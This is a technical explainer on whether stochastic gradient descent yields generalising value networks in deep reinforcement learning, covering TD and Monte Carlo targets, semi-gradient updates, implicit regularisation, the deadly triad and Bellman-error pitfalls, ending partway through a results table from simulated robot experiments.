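# Does stochastic gradient descent find generalising solutions in deep reinforcement learning?

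## What is a generalising solution when a network learns values?

In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks learn to act from rewards rather than from examples labelled with the right answer. Researchers have used it to build agents that beat people at Atari games, to control robots and to tune language models. Many of its methods train a network solely to predict future reward, using stochastic gradient descent, the same procedure used to train image classifiers. With image classifiers, stochastic gradient descent tends to find solutions that also work on images outside the training data. Whether it does the same for networks that predict reward depends first on what counts as working on new data.

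### Gradient descent and unseen data

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, or weights, written together as $w$. In supervised learning a dataset pairs each input $x$ with a correct answer $y$, and a loss measures how far the network's output $f_w(x)$ lies from $y$, often as the squared difference. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws an example or a small batch at random, works out which change in the weights would reduce the loss on it fastest, and takes a small step that way:

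$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,[\,y - f_w(x)\,]\,\nabla_w f_w(x)$$

Here the gradient $\nabla_w f_w(x)$ lists how strongly the output responds to each weight, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The steps have to be small because correcting the whole error on one example in a single step would upset the balance of errors across examples, as Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. Practitioners mostly use Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts each weight's step size to its recent gradients.

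Training error is the average loss on the examples used for fitting, and test error is the average loss on fresh examples from the same source. Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples. Such a network can usually reach zero training error with infinitely many settings of the weights, some of which give nonsense on new inputs. Statisticians therefore long expected large models to overfit, with test error falling and then rising as the model grows. In practice, test error often falls again once the model is far larger than a perfect fit requires. *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli, 2025) describes this pattern, called double descent, as widely observed in supervised learning. In supervised learning, a generalising solution is a set of weights with low error on fresh data, and SGD somehow finds one among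 the many that fit the training data equally well.

### States, rewards and values

A reinforcement learning problem consists of an agent and an environment. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the environment responds with a numerical reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The usual model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for what comes next. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

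$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and with $\gamma$ near 1 rewards in the distant future count almost as much as the next one.

The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Both satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation, which for state values reads

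$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma V_\pi(s')\,]$$

In words, a state is worth the next reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent ends up.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with three squares in a column and an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down, and it receives a reward of 1 for leaving through the bottom exit and 0 for every other move. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that always moves down, the bottom square has a value of 1, the middle square $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and the top square $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

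A table of values is enough for three squares, but an Atari screen has far too many possible images for one. Another drawback of a table is that each state has its own entry, so updating one state's value leaves the others unchanged. A value network (or critic) replaces the table with a function $V_w$ or $Q_w$ that uses the same weights for all states, so every update for one state shifts the predictions for others. Generalisation is possible only because the weights are shared, but this sharing also causes much of the difficulty.

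### Two targets, two losses

SGD needs a target, and nobody knows the true values in advance. There are two common substitutes. The agent can play on to the end of the episode and use the return it actually collected, the Monte Carlo return. Or it can look one step ahead and use the observed reward plus the network's own discounted prediction for the next state, which is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Training a prediction towards a target that contains another prediction by the same network is called bootstrapping. The losses differ only in the target:

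$$L_{\mathrm{MC}}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - V_w(s_t))^2\big] \qquad\quad L_{\mathrm{TD}}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t))^2\big]$$

The quantity squared in the TD loss is the TD error, $\delta$, which differs from the value error, the gap between the prediction and the true expected return. Suppose that, partway through training, the network predicts 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80 for the three squares, and the agent then walks from top to bottom.

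| Square | True value | Prediction | Monte Carlo target | TD target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
| Bottom | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 + 0 = 1.00 |

All three predictions are too low, by 0.20 to 0.31. Their mean squared error is about 0.075 against the Monte Carlo targets but about 0.019, a quarter as much, against the TD targets. The difference is clearest at the top square, where the TD error is 0.04 although the value is off by 0.31, because the TD target uses the middle square's prediction, which is also too low.

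TD learning also takes longer to reach correct values. In Murphy's worked example, which starts every estimate at zero and moves each one all the way to its target, the value of moving down becomes correct for the bottom square after the first episode, for the middle square after the second and for the top square after the third. Monte Carlo targets would have corrected all three in one episode.

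This chain favours the Monte Carlo method, though, because nothing in it is random. When rewards and transitions vary, a return is a noisy target because it sums many chance events, and the agent has to wait until the end of the episode to get it. Bootstrapping also makes better use of limited data in an example from Sutton and Barto with eight recorded episodes. One starts in state A, moves to B with reward 0, and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The obvious estimate for the value of B is 3/4. For A, the Monte Carlo estimate is 0, which fits the data perfectly because the only return seen from A was 0. Repeated TD updates on the same data settle on 3/4, because A always led to B. If the process is Markov, 3/4 should do better on future episodes. Sutton and Barto also compared the methods on a random walk with five states,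 averaged over 100 repetitions. TD learning came closer to the true values than the Monte Carlo method did, even though the Monte Carlo method had the lowest possible squared error on the training returns. So even when values are stored in a table rather than a network, the solution with the lowest training error is not necessarily the best. There are also intermediate targets, which use several real rewards followed by a prediction.

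### A gradient with a piece missing

Standard training uses ordinary gradient descent only for the Monte Carlo loss, although the two losses look alike. The Monte Carlo target comes from the environment and does not depend on the weights. The TD target contains $V_w(s')$, so it changes when the weights change. Differentiating the whole TD loss would give the first update below, but standard TD learning uses the second.

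$$\text{full gradient:}\quad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\delta\,[\nabla_w V_w(s) - \gamma \nabla_w V_w(s')]$$

$$\text{semi-gradient:}\quad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\delta\,\nabla_w V_w(s)$$

The semi-gradient treats the target as a constant during differentiation, even though it is not one. The chain shows why this is useful. With a separate entry for each state, the semi-gradient raises the top square's prediction from 0.50 towards 0.54 and leaves the middle square unchanged. The full gradient also raises the top square, but it lowers the middle square from 0.60, because that closes the gap too, even though the middle square is really worth 0.90. Information about reward should pass from later states to earlier ones, and the full gradient also lets it pass the other way. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) compared methods of both kinds in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* and found that full-gradient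 training reached the lower error on its own loss but gave the less accurate values.

The TD update has the form of SGD, but Murphy notes that it is not the gradient of any objective function. Results about where SGD converges, or why the solutions it finds generalise, therefore do not automatically apply to TD learning. Sutton and Barto describe weaker guarantees for semi-gradient TD than for SGD with Monte Carlo targets. With Monte Carlo targets and a suitably shrinking learning rate, SGD reaches a local optimum of the squared value error. The comparable guarantee for semi-gradient TD covers functions that are linear in the weights, trained on states as the policy itself visits them. Even then, it only bounds the final squared value error at $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest achievable, which is a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In practice, TD learning often does much better than this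 bound.

In a table, one update changes the prediction by exactly the learning rate times the TD error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) showed that this equality already fails for most linear approximators. In its experiments on a pendulum task and the Atari game Breakout, the mismatch was wider for larger, more nonlinear networks. When states share weights, an update on one state can change its prediction by too much or too little, and can also change the prediction for the next state, which moves the target before the next update.

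### Q-learning, replay buffers and actor-critic methods

The chain example fixed the policy and asked only for its values. To find a good policy as well, Q-learning trains $Q_w(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar w}(s',a')$$

The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest predicted value, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. On-policy methods learn only from data produced by the policy they are evaluating.

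The deep Q-network of 2015, which made the method famous on Atari games, used two devices to keep it stable. The first, a replay buffer, stores past transitions, each a record of state, action, reward and next state. Training draws random batches from the buffer, so the network can use each transition many times and a batch no longer consists of near-identical consecutive frames. The second, the target network, is a delayed copy of the value network with weights $\bar w$, and it supplies the predictions inside the targets. The training program either refreshes this copy periodically or updates it as a moving average of the value network's weights. Between periodic refreshes the target is constant, so fitting it is an ordinary regression problem, and each refresh sets a new one. The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient steps per unit of newly collected data. Raising it lets the network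 learn more from each transition.

These devices help, but they have no general guarantee. A well-known counterexample by the computer scientist Leemon Baird, which Murphy reproduces, has seven states, rewards that are all zero and a linear value function with eight weights. The function can represent the true values exactly, with every weight set to zero. But if the data come from a policy that mostly takes one action, and the policy being evaluated always takes the other, plain TD updates drive the weights towards infinity.

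Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is itself a network $\pi_\theta$ that outputs action probabilities, and the update makes an action more likely in proportion to its value. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, write the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\; Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,]$$

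The simplest policy gradient methods use the Monte Carlo return in place of $Q$ and need no critic. Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, to choose actions and a critic to predict returns. In many versions, the actor learns from the critic's TD error, which indicates whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. A critic that generalises badly then misdirects the actor's updates.

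A network can learn values online or offline. An online agent keeps acting while it learns, so each change in its policy changes the data it will train on next. If the critic overrates an action, the agent will probably try it and collect evidence it can use to correct the mistake. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset recorded earlier, so the agent can't collect such evidence.

### Four meanings of "generalises"

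Low test error is more or less enough to show that a classifier generalises. Value networks have no single equivalent measure, and researchers use at least four.

The closest equivalent to validation in supervised learning is to measure the TD error on held-out transitions. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) did this on tasks including one where a simulated humanoid learns to crawl, with held-out transitions from the same distribution as the replay buffer. The measure takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the true values. But the target network produces the targets used to calculate the error, so they change during training. Fu and colleagues point out that the targets also depend on actions that don't appear in the data, which makes the distinction between training and validation less clear.

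Value error on unseen states better reflects a critic's purpose. It is the difference between the predicted value and the return the policy would actually earn from those states. This is often impossible to measure outside a simulator, but an experimenter with a simulator can estimate the true return by starting from a chosen state, running the policy many times and averaging the returns.

Papers usually feature another measure, the return the agent collects in its training environment. Collecting this return takes some generalisation, since the agent seldom sees exactly the same screen twice in a large game, but the game is still the one that supplied the training data.

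The most demanding sense is high return in new environments, such as those with different levels, layouts or physics. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalises the usual set-up, in which the agent trains on a subset of a family of environments and is tested on the whole family. Lyle and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the return on the training environments minus the return on the test environments. A small gap is not enough, because an agent that gets zero return in every environment also has a gap of zero.

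In the three-square example, a critic can do badly on one of these measures and well on the others. With the best possible play, moving down is worth 0.81, 0.90 and 1 from the top, middle and bottom squares, and moving up is worth 0, about 0.73 and 0.81. A critic whose predictions are all ten times too large has value errors as high as 9, but its prediction for moving down is still the higher one in every square, so the agent goes straight to the rewarded exit and earns the full return. If the dataset lacked the final move through that exit, the same critic would have a TD error of zero on every remaining transition. Fujimoto and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

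Small value errors can do more harm than large ones, because behaviour depends on which action gets the higher value. Suppose the training data never included the middle square, and the network predicts 0.80 for down and 0.83 for up there, each off by only 0.1. The two true values are only 0.17 apart, so these errors rank up above down. The agent then steps down from the top and back up from the middle forever, and its return is 0.

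Suppose the critic has no TD error or value error anywhere in the training chain, and the agent plays perfectly there. We then move the reward to the top exit and point the sign up. During training the sign always pointed down, so the data didn't distinguish "follow the sign" from "go down". An agent that learned "go down" leaves by the wrong exit and gets no reward. It generalised in three of the senses but failed completely in the fourth.

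Real experiments can fail to measure any of the four. Veselý and colleagues looked for double descent in reinforcement learning. They rejected the TD loss as a measure because, they argue, it can rise while learning succeeds, for instance when the agent reaches states that are new to it. Instead, they tracked policy entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are, for five network sizes on a small grid game called Frozen Lake. They interpreted the late fall in entropy in their largest networks as the second descent. But low entropy shows only that a policy has settled, and it can settle on a bad route. Veselý and colleagues interpret the quick fall in entropy in their smallest networks this way. They plot neither held-out error nor return in a new environment, and they name tests on unseen environments as the next step.

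## Why does gradient descent generalise in supervised learning, and which conditions change here?

SGD usually finds weights that work on unseen images, but researchers still disagree about why. The main explanations rely on assumptions about supervised learning that are only partly true of value learning, so SGD's success with classifiers is weak evidence about how well critics generalise.

### Networks that can memorise random labels

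Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same classifier on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random labels. The network had about 1.65 million weights and reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was about 86% with the true labels and about 10%, no better than guessing, with the random ones. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. A larger network fitted 95% of random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories.

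Classical theory explains good test results by limits on what a model can fit. A model that fits the data but is too simple to memorise noise has probably found a real pattern. This network could memorise noise, so this explanation doesn't apply. Explicit regularisation doesn't explain much either, since cropping the images at random and penalising large weights raised test accuracy only from 86% to 89%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as a puzzle. Much research on this question has turned to implicit regularisation, a training procedure's tendency to reach some perfect fits rather than others without any penalty in the loss.

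### The shortest solution in linear regression

The same puzzle has an exact answer in linear regression. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has input $(1, 2)$ and target 5. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits, including $(5,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Each SGD step adds a multiple of the input to the weights, so training from $(0,0)$ can only reach weights of the form $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The only one of these that fits is $(1,2)$. It is also the shortest solution, with length 2.24, compared with 3.16 for $(3,1)$ and 5 for $(5,0)$.

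The loss doesn't favour short solutions. The result comes from the starting point and the direction of the updates, and starting at $(3,0)$ would have led to $(3.4, 0.8)$ instead. The shortest solution also isn't always the right one. For a new input $(2,1)$, the three solutions predict 10, 7 and 4, and the training example doesn't determine which is correct.

The argument extends to any linear model with more weights than examples. Zhang and colleagues fitted such a model perfectly to images of handwritten digits, after a standard transformation of the inputs, and got a test error of 1.2% with no regularisation. Further preprocessing halved the error but lengthened the solution from about 220 to 390, so a shorter solution does not reliably generalise better.

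### What noise adds

In a neural network, how strongly the output responds to each weight depends on the other weights, and noise can then move the solution even after the training error reaches zero. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied SGD with fresh random noise added to the label at every step. They proved that a perfect fit is stable under this procedure only if it is a local minimum, among all perfect fits, of

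$$R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla_w f_w(x_i) \rVert^2$$

This is the average squared length of the output's gradient, so it measures how much the network's predictions on the training data change when the weights move slightly.

A network with two weights shows how this works. Let the output be $ab$ and the target 1. Both $(a,b) = (1,1)$ and $(4, \tfrac14)$ fit, but $R = a^2 + b^2$ is 2 for the first and about 16 for the second. If the noisy label differs from the output by $\delta$, an SGD step adds $\eta\delta b$ to $a$ and $\eta\delta a$ to $b$. Multiplying out gives

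$$a^2 - b^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1 - \eta^2\delta^2)\,(a^2 - b^2)$$

Without label noise, $\delta$ is zero at a perfect fit, so the weights stay at $(4,\tfrac14)$. Label noise keeps $\delta$ varying, and every step then makes the two weights slightly more equal. At a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of ±1, each step removes about 0.01% of the imbalance, but tens of thousands of steps remove nearly all of it.

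These two settings compute the same function, so this drift doesn't change any predictions, but in larger networks it can. Blanc and colleagues trained a model to recover a simple 100-by-100 matrix from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without the noise but fell to zero with it, though much more slowly than training error did.

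*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) extended this local result to the whole course of training. It showed that SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty. For small learning rates, the penalty is proportional to $R$ near a perfect fit, and it is stronger with a higher learning rate, more noise or smaller batches. Both theorems rely on noise that the experimenter adds. Ordinary SGD gets its noise from the random choice of examples, and this noise disappears once every example fits. Damian and colleagues point out that ordinary SGD therefore stays at a perfect fit if it starts there, even if that fit generalises poorly. Blanc and colleagues suggest that ordinary SGD might behave like SGD with label noise on data that are hard to fit, but they did not prove it.

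### Do flat solutions generalise better?

At a perfect fit, $R$ equals the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the squared loss, which measures the loss's total curvature. The label-noise theorems therefore support the flat-minima hypothesis, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s. Weights in a flat region can be specified less precisely, so they give a simpler description of the data, and simpler descriptions should generalise better.

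The two-weight network also illustrates a well-known objection by Laurent Dinh and colleagues. The settings $(1,1)$ and $(4,\tfrac14)$ give identical predictions, but the second is eight times as sharp. Linear regression has the reverse problem. Zhang and colleagues note that all perfect fits have the same curvature, although their predictions on new inputs can differ greatly.

Researchers have since devised measures of sharpness that such rescaling doesn't affect. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, applied two of them to image classifiers. Networks trained with weight penalties, altered images or an optimiser designed to find flat regions often ended at sharper minima than networks trained without them, and generalised better. Among the networks trained without them, flatter solutions had smaller gaps between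 training and test performance. So flatness may help compare networks trained in the same way, but it doesn't explain why some training methods lead to better generalisation.

SGD may also not seek flatness at all. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) exactly solved a model of a deep linear network with several outputs and noisy labels. In this model, SGD minimises how much the gradient fluctuates between batches. That leads to the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong, and uncorrelated, across the outputs. Otherwise, SGD reduces the network's sensitivity where labels are noisy and allows more where they are clean, which can raise total sensitivity. With two outputs, one ten times as noisy as the other, a very deep network ends up roughly ten times as sharp as the flattest solution. Switching from SGD to gradient descent on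 the full dataset stopped the sharpening, so in this model the noise from sampling batches causes it.

The solution covers small learning rates and describes the end point of training, not the path to it. Xu and colleagues also found that sharpness increased as the noise became more unequal in nonlinear networks, including transformers. They point out that the earlier label-noise theorems concerned networks with one output, where no such inequality can arise. A critic that outputs a single state value also has only one output, so this particular doubt matters less for it.

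The optimiser matters more, because deep reinforcement learning mostly uses Adam. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) proves that, under label noise, SGD minimises the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights, while Adam minimises the sum of their square roots. For two perfect fits with curvatures $(4,4)$ and $(9,0)$, the sums are 8 and 9, so SGD favours the first, but the sums of square roots are 4 and 3, so Adam favours the second. Adam therefore favours solutions whose curvature is concentrated in few weights. In the paper's experiments, this bias let Adam recover a sparse linear rule from less data than SGD needed, but gave it no advantage in recovering low-rank matrices.

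Even the direction of Adam's bias depends on its settings. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, analysed the setting that controls Adam's memory of past squared gradients. With large batches, a longer memory pushes training towards sharper regions, while with small batches it can counteract this push. Their language-model experiments supported these predictions. There is therefore still no established explanation for why networks generalise well in supervised learning, although it is well established that they do.

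### Four conditions that value learning changes

The explanations above all concern a setting in which the examples and their targets are fixed (apart from random noise), each step follows the gradient of a loss, and a lower loss on fresh data means a better model. Value learning changes these conditions to different degrees.

| Training set-up | Fixed targets | Stable data | Update is a loss gradient | Low held-out loss means success |
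|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Monte Carlo returns, fixed dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes | For value error, but not always for return |
| TD learning, fixed dataset | No | Yes | Generally no | Not reliably |
| Online Q-learning | No | No | Generally no | Not reliably |

Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, describe the first change precisely. They write the loss with separate weights for the target and the prediction:

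$$H(\bar w, w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma V_{\bar w}(s') - V_w(s))^2\big]$$

The supervised theory could apply while $\bar w$ is fixed, as it is between target network updates. But plain TD learning copies $w$ into $\bar w$ after every step, so it never finishes minimising any one of these losses.

Online learning also changes the inputs, and a network trained on changing data can gradually lose its ability to learn (plasticity loss). The loss differs from that in supervised learning too, because a critic can have zero TD error on its data and still have large value errors, as in the previous section's example.

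Monte Carlo regression on a fixed dataset keeps the first three conditions, so comparing it with TD learning on the same data tests the effect of bootstrapping without changing data. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) used the label-noise theory in *DR3* to derive a different regulariser for TD learning.

### An update that is not the gradient of any function

The previous section's chain of squares is enough to show that TD learning need not follow the gradient of any loss. Take its middle and bottom squares, each with its own weight, $w_m$ and $w_b$, and a policy that always moves down. If both squares appear equally often, the average TD update is proportional to

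$$g_m = 0.9\,w_b - w_m, \qquad g_b = 1 - w_b$$

No smooth loss has $g_m$ and $g_b$ as its downhill slopes. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth loss, so the derivative of $g_m$ with respect to $w_b$ would have to equal the derivative of $g_b$ with respect to $w_m$, but the first is 0.9 and the second is 0. With Monte Carlo targets of 0.9 and 1, both derivatives are 0. The full gradient of the TD loss adds $-0.9\,(0.9\,w_b - w_m)$ to $g_b$, a term the semi-gradient leaves out. With this term, both derivatives are 0.9 and the update is a gradient.

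For a neural network, the mismatch comes from the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla Q(x')\,\nabla Q(x)^\top]$ in the derivative of the update, as shown in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024). This term multiplies the gradients at the next and current state-action pairs, and swapping them generally changes the result.

Updates without a loss can still converge. On this chain, TD learning settles $w_b$ at 1 and then $w_m$ at 0.9. But such updates can also circle or spiral outwards, whereas small steps down a fixed loss can't return to a point they have left.

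*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) explains why this doesn't happen when the value function is linear and the data is collected by the policy being evaluated. It constructs a bowl-shaped function whose minimum is the point TD converges to. The average TD update is not this function's gradient, but it makes as much progress towards the minimum as half the gradient would, so standard convergence proofs for gradient descent apply almost unchanged.

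### The deadly triad

This guarantee no longer holds when the data come from another policy, as Baird's seven-state counterexample shows. Asadi and colleagues analyse a smaller case with two states and one weight, where $V(1) = w$ and $V(2) = 2w$. State 1 always leads to state 2. Let state 2 lead back to itself with probability 0.9 and otherwise end the episode. All rewards are zero, so $w = 0$ gives the correct values. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose each round of training fits the current targets as well as possible.

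If the data contain only state 1, its target is $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, and each round multiplies $w$ by 1.8. Raising the value of state 1 to meet its target raises the value of state 2 twice as much, which raises the target again. If the data contain only state 2, each round multiplies $w$ by 0.81, and the error shrinks towards zero. An equal mixture gives a factor of 1.008, so $w$ still grows, though slowly. An agent that starts in state 1 and follows the chain visits state 2 ten times as often as state 1 on average, and data in those proportions give a factor of about 0.83.

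The growth occurs only when bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data are combined, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. Monte Carlo targets would all be zero here and would correct $w$ in one round. With separate weights for the two states, raising one value would no longer raise the other.

TD learning with a nonlinear value function can diverge even on the policy's own data, so the statement in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) that any two of the three ingredients are safe together is too strong for neural networks. However, the deep Q-network combines all three, and Asadi and colleagues observe that divergence is rare in practice. Values can also stay finite and still be wrong, so most failures of critics probably have another explanation.

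### A convergence proof for neural networks

Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* that TD learning converges for a class of neural networks that learn their own features. They work in the mean-field limit, where a two-layer network has infinitely many neurons and training changes the distribution of their weights. They also add random noise to the weights and penalise large ones.

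With a frozen target, noise and the penalty would bring the weights to the best fit at a rate $\rho\tau$, where $\tau$ is the noise level. The proof compares this rate with a constant $L_p$, which measures how strongly changes in the network disturb its own target. If $\rho\tau > L_p$, the network fits the target faster than the target moves, and the weight distribution converges exponentially fast to a unique limit. $L_p$ is proportional to $\gamma$, so the disturbance vanishes when only the next reward counts.

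The same noise and penalty also move the end point away from the true values. When the network can represent those values, and the data come from the policy itself, the root-mean-square value error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,D}$$

Here $D$ measures how far a weight distribution that gives the true values is from the Gaussian that the noise and penalty alone would produce. The theorem also assumes average updates in continuous time, as if the agent had unlimited data. It gives no guarantee for finite networks or random batches, and it doesn't establish how well a network trained on limited data would do on unseen states.

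Settai and colleagues also trained finite networks on simplified versions of two Atari games with fixed policies. In Asterix, the TD error fell and then rose without regularisation, and regularisation suppressed the rise. In Breakout, training was already stable and regularisation helped less. Most of the benefit came from the penalty, and the noise had a modest additional effect. They did not estimate $\rho$ or $L_p$ in either game, so the experiments don't test the condition.

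## Can a value network have low training error and still be wrong?

TD learning can converge and fit its data perfectly even when every value it has learned is badly wrong. This can happen whenever the data omit an action that the policy would take. The network's prediction for that action still enters the targets for earlier states, but it has no target of its own, so the loss doesn't correct it.

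### Errors that leave the loss at zero

Take a fixed policy $\pi$ and let $e(s,a) = Q_w(s,a) - Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the value error. A single TD error depends partly on chance, because the same action can lead to different next states. The Bellman error removes the chance by averaging (and, by convention, reverses the sign):

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = Q_w(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma Q_w(s',a')\,]$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the policy takes in $s'$. The true values have a Bellman error of zero everywhere, so subtracting their equation from this one gives

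$$\varepsilon(s,a) = e(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,e(s',a')\,]$$

Suppose the Bellman error is zero at every state-action pair in the dataset. Then the value error at each pair equals the discount factor $\gamma$ times the average value error at the next pair. If the data include every pair that the policy can reach, all these errors must be zero, because the largest can be at most $\gamma$ times itself and $\gamma$ is less than 1. If a reachable pair is missing, its error can take any value. The same equation then determines the errors at the pairs leading to it, and the loss stays at zero.

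*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a small example in which a manager finds a bus engine at low or high mileage each period and either keeps or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and it stays at high mileage. Replacement costs 0.5 and always leads to low mileage. The discount factor is 0.9. The policy, which is optimal, keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one. The dataset covers every state-action pair except replacement at high mileage, whose value the critic overestimates by 10.

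| Mileage | Action | In the data | True value | Prediction | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | Yes | 5.34 | 13.53 | 8.18 |
| Low | Replace | Yes | 4.31 | 11.67 | 7.36 |
| High | Keep | Yes | 4.08 | 13.08 | 9.00 |
| High | Replace | No | 4.31 | 14.31 | 10.00 |

Keeping the engine at high mileage always leads to the missing pair, whose value error is 10, so the error for keeping it is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Keeping it at low mileage leads to the missing pair half the time and back to the same choice otherwise, so its error $e$ satisfies $e = 0.9\,(0.5e + 0.5 \times 10)$, which gives $e = 8.18$. Replacing it at low mileage is always followed by keeping it at low mileage, so the error is $0.9 \times 8.18 = 7.36$. The Bellman error is still zero on all three observed pairs.

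This critic still ranks the actions correctly, so a manager who follows it loses nothing. An underestimate can reverse the ranking. At high mileage, replacing is truly worth only 0.23 more than keeping. Underrating the missing pair by $x$ lowers the prediction for replacing by $x$ but the prediction for keeping by only $0.9x$, so keeping looks better once $x$ exceeds 2.31. With an error of −5, the Bellman error on the data is again zero, but the manager would never replace an engine, and would earn 3.45 instead of 5.34 starting from low mileage and 2.00 instead of 4.31 starting from high mileage.

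### Which zero-error solution does training reach?

Fujimoto and colleagues proved the general result. Applying the equation above repeatedly along the policy's path gives

$$e(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\,]$$

where the path starts at $(s,a)$. A value error is therefore the discounted sum of all the Bellman errors ahead, including those at pairs outside the dataset. In the engine example, the missing pair has a Bellman error of $10 - 0.9 \times 8.18 = 2.64$, and this one number accounts for every value error in the table. It follows that if the policy can reach even one missing pair from the data, some value function has zero Bellman error on the whole dataset and an arbitrarily large value error at a pair within it.

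This problem comes from the objective and the coverage of the data. An optimiser that fits the data better can't fix it alone, because the Bellman error is already zero. But the theorem only proves that bad solutions exist, not that SGD finds them. The engine example has one zero-error solution for each possible error at the missing pair, and which one SGD reaches depends on how the critic generalises to that pair. A table that starts at zero never updates the missing entry, which leaves it 4.31 too low, so the manager never replaces the engine. A network that gives replacement the same value at both mileages would recover all four true values from the same incomplete data, because the two replacement values are equal in this example.

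### Tests on simulated robots

To see whether such failures occur in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues took an expert policy for each of five simulated robot tasks and collected datasets of a million transitions from either the expert or noisy copies of it. At a noise level of 0.3, for example, the copy took a random action 30% of the time and slightly altered the expert's action otherwise. They then trained critics to estimate the noise-free expert's values, using either Bellman residual minimisation, which follows the full gradient of the TD loss, or fitted Q-evaluation, which uses the semi-gradient with a target network. The tasks and the expert were deterministic, so the TD error and the Bellman error were identical. They could also find the true value of any state-action pair almost exactly, by resetting the simulator to it and running the expert for 1,000 steps.

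The results for a simulated humanoid were as follows, with the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value:

| Noise in the data | Full gradient: Bellman error | Full gradient: value error | Semi-gradient: Bellman error | Semi-gradient: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
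| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

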